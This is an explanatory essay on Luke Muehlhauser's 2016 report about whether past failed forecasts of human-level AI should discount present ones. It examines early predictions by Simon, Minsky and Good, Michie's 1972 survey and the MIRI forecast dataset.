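# Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 report "What should we learn from past AI forecasts?"

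## What the report asked and how it was done

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* is a 2016 report on the history of predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). Luke Muehlhauser wrote it for his employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wanted to know whether the failure of old forecasts of human-level AI is a reason to trust present ones less.

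Researchers have made such forecasts almost since the field began. AI took shape as a discipline around the Dartmouth Conference, a summer workshop in 1956, and some of the field's founders soon predicted machines that would match the human mind within a couple of decades, but none appeared in that time. Many histories describe a slump in funding and confidence in the 1970s, a commercial boom in the 1980s and then another slump. These slumps are usually called "AI winters". People who know this history often draw a lesson from it about current AI predictions, and Muehlhauser set out to check whether the history supports that lesson.

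### Origin and purpose

The report appeared in early May 2016, and Muehlhauser updated it that September. He wrote it to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of potential risks from advanced AI, especially its thinking about AI timelines (estimates of when some level of AI, usually human-level, will arrive). Holden Karnofsky (2016), Open Philanthropy's director, announced that May that the organisation planned to make those risks a major priority. In the announcement, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he added that he would rank the cause lower if he saw no real chance of very powerful AI within twenty years.

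Muehlhauser had already surveyed other evidence about AI timelines in October 2015, on a page titled *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* It covered surveys of experts, extrapolations of trends in computing power, and attempts to guess the shortest path from existing systems to human-level ones. His answer to the title's question was "Very little." The page also quoted a list of common complaints about AI forecasts compiled by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI timelines. One complaint was that AI researchers have always been optimistic and always been wrong. Grace did not find it compelling, while Muehlhauser said only that he did not necessarily find it compelling as stated. He did not examine the historical record until the following spring, when he wrote the 2016 report and added a summary of it to the timelines page.

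By his own account, Muehlhauser had followed the small field of AI forecasting closely since 2011. That year, the board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, asked him to become its Executive Director. He wrote about AI forecasting at MIRI in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he told MIRI's supporters that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later separated, and would start on 1 June.

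This background was an advantage because he knew the literature and many of the people in it. It also gives readers some reason for caution. The work of MIRI, his former employer, would look less urgent if forecasts of advanced AI deserved a heavy discount, and MIRI commissioned some of the evidence he examines, a collection of individual forecasts known as the MIRI dataset. He does, however, draw attention to the social ties between the people who assembled the dataset and the people whose forecasts are in it.

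### The standard story as an argument

Muehlhauser reports that he and his colleagues had "encountered the view" that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that today's projections are therefore likely to be too optimistic. Karnofsky had heard a stronger claim in conversation, that the "false alarms" of the past mean we should heavily discount the analysis of today's researchers. A related view is common among writers on the field's history. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, an online publication on the history of technology, AI moves through a cycle in which "the booms have always been followed by busts", and the current excitement raises the risk of repeating old mistakes.

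One may call this the standard story. As an argument it has two premises:

1. AI researchers have over-hyped their field repeatedly.
2. Over-hype in the past predicts over-hype in the present.

If both are true, current forecasts are probably too optimistic, and a sensible person lowers their confidence in them by some amount, called the discount.

Muehlhauser does not lay the argument out in this form, but the parts of his report fit fairly well under the two premises. Most of the report examines the claim of repetition. He looks at the forecasts of 1956 to 1973, the mood of the field after its early disappointments, and the boom of the 1980s, asking each time whether people were predicting human-level AI or something much smaller. A wave of enthusiasm for business software can end in a crash without anyone having forecast a machine with general intelligence, and such a crash is weak evidence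 that forecasts of human-level AI tend to be too early. He examines the MIRI dataset for a similar reason, because a pattern in a lopsided collection may reflect how the collectors searched.

Muehlhauser never directly compares the forecasts of the 1960s with those of 2016, so the second premise, the step from past to present, rests on indirect evidence. His account of the 1970s is relevant because, if researchers learned caution from the founders' failure, later researchers differ from the founders in a way that matters. His long discussion of early critics is relevant because it bears on whether a careful outsider in the 1960s could have seen that the optimists were wrong. If so, a careful outsider today can hope to judge current forecasts on their merits and rely less on the track record. If the optimists would have convinced even a diligent observer, scrutiny offers little protection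 and the record of failure deserves more weight.

### What counts as human-level AI

Muehlhauser focuses on forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term he takes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of expert opinion by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. An AI system counts as HLMI if it can do most of the jobs that people do, and do them no worse than an ordinary person would, whatever methods it uses. Muehlhauser prefers a definition based on capabilities for long-range work because he thinks capabilities are easier to forecast than the particular technology that will deliver them.

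On the timelines page Muehlhauser tightens the definition with four conditions. An HLMI is a machine that can:

- do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- perform each at least as well as the median-skilled person who earns a living at it,
- learn the job with six months of training or less, and
- do the work at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost.

The last condition allows the machine to cost $500,000 an hour where a human worker costs $50, so HLMI in this sense could exist for some time before any ordinary employer found it worth paying for.

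Muehlhauser acknowledges that the numbers are arbitrary. He suggests that someone interested in the labour market might ask instead about machines that can replace median workers in 70% of occupations, after a year's training, at the cost of a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in each after a month of training, at any price. These events could happen many years apart, so two forecasters who agree about the whole course of progress could still give different dates for "human-level AI". He also expects that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last of the required occupations, it will be vastly better than people at many of the others.

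Old forecasts seldom include this detail. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon spoke of what machines would do "in a visible future". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", which would have to be more capable than HLMI. The earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, was about computing systems with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser handles these differences by writing "HLMI (or something like it)" throughout.

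The phrase reflects the difficulty, but readers must still judge whether each quotation counts as a forecast. The list of failures is long if every bold remark about thinking machines counts as a forecast of HLMI, and short if a forecast must state a capability and a date. This choice explains some of the disagreement over how badly the field has done.

HLMI also differs slightly from what Open Philanthropy cared about most. Karnofsky described the organisation's concern as "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could do that while lacking many human abilities, for example by speeding up scientific research. The record of HLMI forecasts therefore bears only indirectly on Open Philanthropy's question.

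### How Muehlhauser worked

Muehlhauser had not searched the literature for the timelines page because he felt he already knew where the best recent work was. The study of past forecasts took more research, and he describes three things he did.

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI. Those he cites most include books by Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier, Harvey Newquist and the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, and the historical chapter of the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The histories disagree on some points, such as when the first AI winter began and how much overall funding suffered. He presents the conflicting accounts without always choosing between them.

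He also tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. This is the most valuable part of the method, because secondary sources tend to repeat stories about failed forecasts from one another, and Muehlhauser says he often found discrepancies between those sources and the originals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied making one of the most quoted forecasts of the period, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.

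In the remaining exercise, a thought experiment, Muehlhauser asked how he would have responded to the optimists and their critics if he had been making his own predictions at the time. In one version he imagined himself as a research analyst for a major funder of the day, such as the US defence research agency DARPA, a job close to the one he held in 2016. The exercise helps counter the habit of treating every past error as obvious. It is also the weakest evidence in the report, as he recognises, because he cannot read a critique from 1965 without knowing how the next fifty years went.

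### The five key impressions

Muehlhauser puts his findings at the head of the report and calls them "key impressions". In brief they are as follows.

- Hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, although people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions of those years.
- After about 1973 few experts seem to have discussed HLMI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the failure of the earlier optimism.
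- The second major period of hype, in the early 1980s, seems to have been more about expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules to one narrow field, than about HLMI.
- The MIRI dataset is not very diverse, since about 70% of its forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.
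- Muehlhauser cannot be confident that critics of the early optimism would have persuaded him at the time, though he guesses that the most substantive of them, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, would have.

### Limits that Muehlhauser acknowledges

Muehlhauser chose the word "impressions" deliberately. He calls his investigation "necessarily incomplete and non-systematic", and says he cannot easily summarize all the evidence behind his views. He instead provides many quotations and a list of sources, most with archived copies, so that readers can check individual quotations. His selection is much harder to check because he doesn't explain how he chose which books to consult or which passages to quote.

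Muehlhauser did not have time to consult Margaret Boden's 2006 history of cognitive science, which he thinks may be the most substantial history of AI he left unread, and he does not know whether her account fits his. He also did not collect and synthesize funding figures, although his sources often contained them. That omission matters for any claim about AI winters, since a fall in funding is a large part of what the term means. He concentrated on the earliest years and suggests that someone could study the 1970s through the 2000s more thoroughly. In his reading, he also found several forecasts that are missing from the MIRI dataset, and he suspects there are many more.

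Muehlhauser suggests further checks that he did not do, such as asking the surviving founders what they had expected at the time, or comparing successive editions of AI textbooks. He would also like to know whether other people who read similar sources form roughly the same impressions as he did, and how many AI scientists who were active for most of the field's history share his impressions.

Muehlhauser opens the report by asking whether to adjust present views in light of earlier predictions. He gives findings that bear on the question but doesn't say how large the discount should be. It can't be inferred from his own published estimate either. In the October 2015 version of the timelines page, Muehlhauser (2015) gave a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for the arrival of HLMI, and he kept that interval after adding the summary of past forecasts. The interval may just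 have been too loose to reflect a change, since he remarked that on another day he might as easily have said 15 to 90 years, or 10 to 150.

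## What early AI researchers predicted, read in the original sources

The original texts support Muehlhauser's impression that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. He also argues that people exaggerate some of the best-known predictions. The texts support this for a famous quotation from Marvin Minsky, but much less for an equally famous one from Herbert Simon.

### From the Dartmouth proposal to Simon's 1957 talk

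The first plan by AI's founders was fairly modest. In 1955 Minsky, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that included getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

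Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, find the full proposal careful and well organised. The organisers also had grounds for confidence, since computers already did mathematical work that had required highly skilled people, and there was little reason to suspect that parsing English would be far harder. Armstrong and his co-authors still call the predictions very wrong, because every task on the list proved much harder than the organisers supposed. That may be a fair verdict on the summer's plan, but the proposal should not count as a failed forecast of HLMI, because it predicted only an advance on one or more problems, which falls far short of human-level intelligence.

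Simon was bolder in 1957, in a talk he wrote with his collaborator Allen Newell. An economics blog reprints long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it,
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem,
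- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

He added that "machines that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that they would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

Simon admitted to his audience that the evidence was limited because successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". His examples included a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, a theorem prover that he and Newell had built with the programmer J. C. Shaw, a program that played checkers fairly well, and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint.

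IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reports a 1994 interview in which Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of only four. Simon had predicted ten years, so his estimate of the error, made three years before the match, was about right.

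Simon did not say when machines would be as versatile as the human mind. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions that Simon was thinking of the next few decades. That inference is reasonable given how the founders thought about chess. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall young AI scientists' faith that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. For someone who believed that, predicting when a computer would become chess champion was close to predicting when machines would reach general intelligence.

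### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky was less inclined to give dates. In the introduction to *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field he submitted in October 1960, he expected an era "quite possibly dominated" by intelligent problem-solving machines, but declined to guess about the future. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 and lived until 2016, so measured by his own lifetime, the forecast covered 55 years. It is also a weak forecast because it says only that machines "may" surpass us.

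By 1967 Minsky was more definite. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is a forecast of something like HLMI, by about 1992 to 1997 if a generation is 25 to 30 years.

The evidence about McCarthy is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in a 1988 book that McCarthy set up his Stanford laboratory in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec was writing 25 years later, and Muehlhauser cites no document from 1963 that states the goal. McCarthy himself said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was "harder than we thought", which confirms that he was optimistic in 1956 but not how soon he expected AI to succeed. Muehlhauser guesses that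 McCarthy's early expectations resembled those of Simon and Minsky.

### I. J. Good's dates

I. J. Good made the clearest series of dated forecasts. He lectured at IBM in December 1958, and the company published the text in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That is a range of 13⅓ to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989 counting from 1959, with 1979 as the central date.

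Good's guess of 1972 to 1989 is less confident than it sounds. He made it conditional on someone building the machine within 100 years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not. He also didn't say how probable he thought the range was, given that condition. If he saw a 60% chance of the machine being built within 100 years, and a two-thirds chance that it would then fall in his range, his overall probability for 1972 to 1989 would have been about 40%.

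He thought the huge number of neurons in the human cortex counted against early success. But he expected electronic parts to become small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he thought intelligent design could avoid much of evolution's waste. He also doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly good enough to design a better one, at which point an "explosion" would follow and machines would take over all the problems of science. His "really useful" brain was therefore at least as ambitious a target as HLMI.

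Good returned to the question several times:

| Year of statement | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that could learn to design its successor | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before 2001 | At most 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

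In 1962 he reasoned that the main difficulty was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby's would then cost many times as much, and matching a baby Newton's a small percentage more. He estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

Good probably wasn't revising his best guess of 1978 when he forecast in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2001. The two forecasts are compatible, and an opening note to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) traces the article to talks he gave from October 1962 onwards. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) did change his central date, to 1994. That was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate, or two years for each year that had passed.

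Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 2004, when the last of these ranges ended, so Good's forecasts are the clearest case of over-optimism in the record. He also pushed his dates back before the disappointments of the 1970s.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" contains perhaps the most quoted forecast of the period, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon meant anything like HLMI, since he expected people to keep a comparative advantage over these machines in many areas.

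In the surrounding passage, Simon argues that firms will automate the tasks in which machines have the greatest relative advantage in productivity and leave the rest to people. He expects machines to be technologically capable of any human work, but he argues that people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

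But a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that someone else does better. Suppose a firm has one machine and ten clerks. In an hour, the machine can check 1,000 invoices or settle 20 complaints, while a clerk can check 10 invoices or settle 2 complaints. The machine is a hundred times as productive as a clerk at invoices but only ten times as productive at complaints. If the machine settles 20 complaints, the firm gives up 1,000 invoice checks. If the ten clerks settle them, it gives up only 100. The firm therefore does better by leaving complaints to the clerks, even though the machine is faster at both jobs.

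Langlois quotes Simon's own illustration, which works the same way. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and their decisions were equally good, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle the grievances. Langlois concludes that, in Simon's argument, the division of work between people and computers depends on economics rather than on any inherent limit to AI.

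The comparative-advantage passage is therefore evidence of what jobs Simon expected people to have in 1980, but much weaker evidence of what he thought machines would be able to do. HLMI is defined by what machines can do. Muehlhauser's stricter definition even allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as the worker it matches, so most people could still have jobs in a world with HLMI.

Other parts of Simon's essay support the usual reading. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes some of them in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM, as evidence that early researchers "consistently and spectacularly" overestimated their methods. Langlois quotes them at greater length, with page numbers. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also said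 he would be surprised if it took more than a decade to duplicate the brain's capacity for solving problems and handling information.

Some evidence supports a milder reading, though the best of it lies outside the passage Muehlhauser cites. Simon thought that replacing human eyes, hands and legs was "much further" off than replacing the brain. Haigh says Simon expected a larger share of the workforce to be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout is an elephant driver) and a smaller share to be scientists and executives. This is hard to reconcile with a prediction that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, although "further" than ten years could still mean less than twenty.

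Simon (1966) also wrote a letter to the *New York Review of Books* playing down fears of automation. He argued that the problems of that generation and the next would be ones of scarcity. He expected average income to reach $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, or growth of about 3.5% a year. Someone who expected cheap machines to take over all human work within his career would have forecast faster growth. Simon may have thought the machines would stay expensive, or he may not have believed his AI forecast firmly enough to let it affect his economics. Either way, he seems to have predicted HLMI without predicting transformative AI.

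### The *Life* article

Muehlhauser's account of the forecast with the shortest timeline in this period is better supported. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then "begin to educate itself" and reach genius level within a few months. If the quotation were genuine, Minsky would have been forecasting that HLMI would arrive between 1973 and 1978.

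Minsky denied saying it. Three books that Muehlhauser consulted carry the denial:

- McCorduck's history reports that he wrote "a long rebuttal" of quotations that Darrach attributed to him.
- Daniel Crevier's history reports that he "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print, and issued a letter denouncing the article.
- In an interview that David Stork published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

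All three accounts go back to Minsky, who had an obvious interest in disowning the remark, so they are not independent. Armstrong and his co-authors warn that people misremember their own failed predictions as better than they were. That is a good reason to discount an interview from 1997, but a much weaker one to discount a protest from the time of publication, so the timing favors Minsky.

Other evidence also suggests that Darrach was unreliable. His article opens with him following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watching it push a ramp into place. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He claims that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions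 from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get along a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Darrach invented the quotation. Muehlhauser did not find Minsky's rebuttal and asks whether anyone still has a copy. He also couldn't establish what Minsky believed at the time. In the 1997 interview, Minsky said he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest statement of this view Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The earliest source for Minsky's agreement is from 1981, so both men could have adopted the view after the early forecasts failed.

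The *Life* quotation should probably not count as evidence of what Minsky predicted, but his 1967 statement still shows optimism, since it implies a wait of about a generation. Darrach's claim that other researchers commonly asked for 15 years should also carry little weight, because it depends on the same reporting as the quotation.

### Cautious voices inside the field

Muehlhauser contrasts these forecasts with some more conservative statements, including one from J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider was a psychologist who later ran the US defence research office that paid for much of the AI work at MIT and Stanford. He proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. To show that this was worth developing, he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking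 "of military significance" until 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Licklider's "500" is certainly cautious, but the central date, 1980, is much less so. Simon expected machines to be capable of any human work by then, and Good's early guesses were within two years of it. The study group did have a smaller achievement in mind, so Licklider is best read as taking the optimists' date seriously but placing little faith in it.

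Shannon, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, is a better example. At a panel discussion in 1961, he described the attempts to simulate thought as only a qualified success. He accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain if someone could describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could. Pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually hard for existing machines. He suspected that these abilities needed a different type of computer, in which large groups of components share each function, and that such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

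In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb where no exact procedure exists. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of neurons in a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Those networks had a few thousand neurons at best, and he put the number in the brain at ten billion. He thought that machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

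Shannon gave no date either, and he warned in the same article that predictions about technology are more often too conservative than too bold. Muehlhauser's impression that Shannon did not consider HLMI plausible within a few decades is an inference, but the text supports it. Shannon was probably more highly regarded than Simon or Minsky at the time, so anyone looking for an expert opinion in 1963 could have found a sober one.

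### Who left a forecast behind

Most early publications on AI contain nothing about how soon HLMI might arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected fast progress. If so, the surviving quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The effect could be large. In a field of 100 researchers, 20 might expect HLMI within two decades and 80 might not. If half of the optimists but only one in twenty of the others published a forecast, the record would contain ten optimistic forecasts and four cautious ones. A historian who counted them would wrongly conclude that most of the field was optimistic.

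How far this happened is hard to tell. Apart from Shannon, Muehlhauser found no AI scientist of the period who put pessimistic expectations in writing, so the case for a cautious majority rests mainly on silence. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy, all optimists, founded the three leading AI laboratories, and Haigh counts all four among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Their hopes shaped the field's plans and public image, whatever their colleagues privately thought. A survey could have recorded those colleagues' views, but the earliest one that Muehlhauser knows of dates from 1972.

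## Surveys, collected forecasts and the history after 1970

The computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey were far more cautious than AI's founders had been in print.

### The 1972 survey

Donald Michie, who directed an AI laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in 1973. The participants were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. One question asked how long it would take to build computing systems with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The shares add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding.)

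Counting from 1972, these answers correspond to arrival by 1992, between 1992 and 2022, or after 2022. No such system existed by 2022, so the largest group, which chose the last of these periods, was right, and the other 59% of respondents were too optimistic.

The survey measured opinion only roughly. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that it seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so people who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded up. Grace gives the median answer as 50 years, but that is the top of a wide bracket. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly from 20 to 50 years, the median was about 42 years, a forecast of 2014.

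Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, either. Someone who answered "more than 50 years" might have put the chance of success within 20 years at 2% or at 30%, and a funder would treat those two opinions very differently.

The poll's origin was also unclear for a long time. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary of the results, leaves open whether Michie ran it himself. Powell (2023) uses archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* to show that he did. Michie first handed out the questionnaire in June 1972 at a small conference on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence. He later sent it to the 67 scientists, though it is still unknown how he chose them.

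At the time, the mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the government, and Michie knew that the review would shift money away from his own work. He therefore had a reason to present the field as promising, and his decision to publish such distant dates anyway makes the survey more credible. The respondents did not dismiss the goal. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial.

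Other experts of the time expressed similar views. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI specialists when particular products would reach the prototype stage and the market. The paper described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. Two of the four authors worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which developed the robot Shakey.

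AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares Michie's 1972 poll with ten surveys made from 2005 onwards. The poll's median of fifty years was the third longest of the eleven, and medians of 20 to 40 years were common in the later surveys. Even with a corrected median of about 42 years, the 1972 respondents would not look more optimistic than the later ones. Grace concludes that AI researchers can't simply have predicted "twenty years" in every year since Dartmouth.

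AI Impacts counts 63 respondents to the 1972 survey, more than ten times the number of pre-1980 forecasts in its own edition of the MIRI dataset. That makes the survey the best single piece of evidence about what ordinary researchers expected in the early 1970s. It can't show what they expected in 1960, because by 1972 they had seen 16 years of slow progress.

### What Armstrong and Sotala found in the MIRI dataset

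The MIRI dataset covers a much longer period. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and collected 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. Stuart Armstrong put the data online in *AI timeline prediction data*, where he thanked Muehlhauser and the institute for commissioning and paying for it. Muehlhauser's 2016 report therefore assessed a collection he had helped to create.

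Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 predictions that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which AI was 50% likely if the forecaster gave one. He had to use judgement for some statements, such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or an end date.

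They tested two popular theories about how people choose dates for their AI forecasts. One was the Maes-Garreau law, that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The other theory is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years. A forecaster who picks such a date seems to be working on something relevant but runs little risk of being proved wrong during their current career. Of the expert forecasts, 21 of 62 (34%) predicted a wait of 16 to 25 years, compared with 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala regard the expert figure as weak evidence for the theory and find the resemblance between experts and non-experts more damaging to the experts.

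Expert forecasts also disagreed widely, often by fifty years, and resembled the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect this from research on expertise, which finds that experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. A forecaster gets no feedback about a machine that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sotala recommend "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline, which means giving more weight to very early dates as well as very late ones, rather than just adding years.

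### AI Impacts' revision

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut the 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, summary results from surveys, predictions the same person made less than ten years apart, and entries that were not about general AI. It also dropped some data that seemed to come from a biased search, and added a few forecasts the collectors had missed. The median date under Armstrong's method stayed at 2030.

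The revised data support Muehlhauser's view that the early years were unusual. All six forecasts from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an independent, even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The real probability was probably higher, because the early forecasters belonged to a small field and probably influenced one another.

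AI Impacts found little difference between forecasts made before and after 2000. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison is a poor test of long-term change.

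### Why failed forecasts are a misleading sample

Because failed forecasts resemble the whole set, Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts argues that selection bias makes this inference wrong. Short forecasts fail sooner than long ones, so they are overrepresented among the failures in any collection.

AI Impacts illustrates the problem with an example in which, for thirty years, people divide their predictions evenly between waits of 10, 20 and 30 years. Suppose they make one forecast of each length in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and AI has not arrived by 2010. By then, all three 10-year forecasts have failed, along with the 20-year forecasts from 1980 and 1990 and the 30-year forecast from 1980. The failures therefore divide 3:2:1 between the three lengths, even though people made equal numbers of each forecast.

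Now suppose that a researcher adds the forecasts made in 2010 and finds the same 3:2:1 pattern in the whole collection. The new forecasts must then look very different from the old ones. This is the smallest set that would produce the match:

| Predicted wait | Made in 1980, 1990 and 2000 | Failed by 2010 | Made in 2010 | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
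| 30 years | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The match that Armstrong and Sotala found is thus a sign that forecasting habits changed, although they took it to mean that habits had stayed the same. The bias would disappear if the rounds of forecasting were a century apart, because every old forecast would have expired before the next round. The bias is serious in the MIRI dataset because the typical predicted wait and the typical gap between forecasts are both around twenty years.

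AI Impacts points out that, in its direct comparison, forecasts made before and after 2000 still predict similar waits. If the older methods were bad, this similarity is some evidence against the newer ones. People who predict the same wait decade after decade may also be ignoring what has happened in between.

A more innocent explanation is that some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive look the same after time has passed. For example, someone who gives AI a 2.3% chance of arriving each year will always expect it to take about 30 years to become more likely than not. Decades without AI don't change that estimate unless they change the 2.3%.

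### Whose forecasts the dataset contains

People who volunteer a forecast in public may differ from those who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, while the rest gave about the same. It estimates the difference at about a decade. For instance, researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a median of 2033 in public statements and 2040 in one survey. Public forecasts may be earlier because people with surprising views are keener to advertise them. The comparison is rough because some of the groups are very small.

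Among forecasts made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. A collector who happened to know more AGI researchers would therefore get an earlier overall date.

This is Muehlhauser's main worry about the dataset. He sorts the 65 forecasts into four categories:

- 5 forecasts that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971,
- 18 by a close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, many of whom discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity on the same mailing lists,
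- 23 from Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012, and
- 29 others.

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The last one is almost certainly a misprint for 19, which gives the right total and fits Muehlhauser's statement that the other three categories cover about 70% of the forecasts (46 of 65 is 71%). Overlap between the categories would not explain the discrepancy, because 29 forecasts in the last category would leave only 36, or 55%, for the other three. The current copy of Muehlhauser's report still has 29.

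Kruel's interviewees included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI scientist Nils Nilsson and the historian Richard Carrier. Kruel asked them roughly the same questions within about two years, so their answers work better as a small survey than as part of a historical series.

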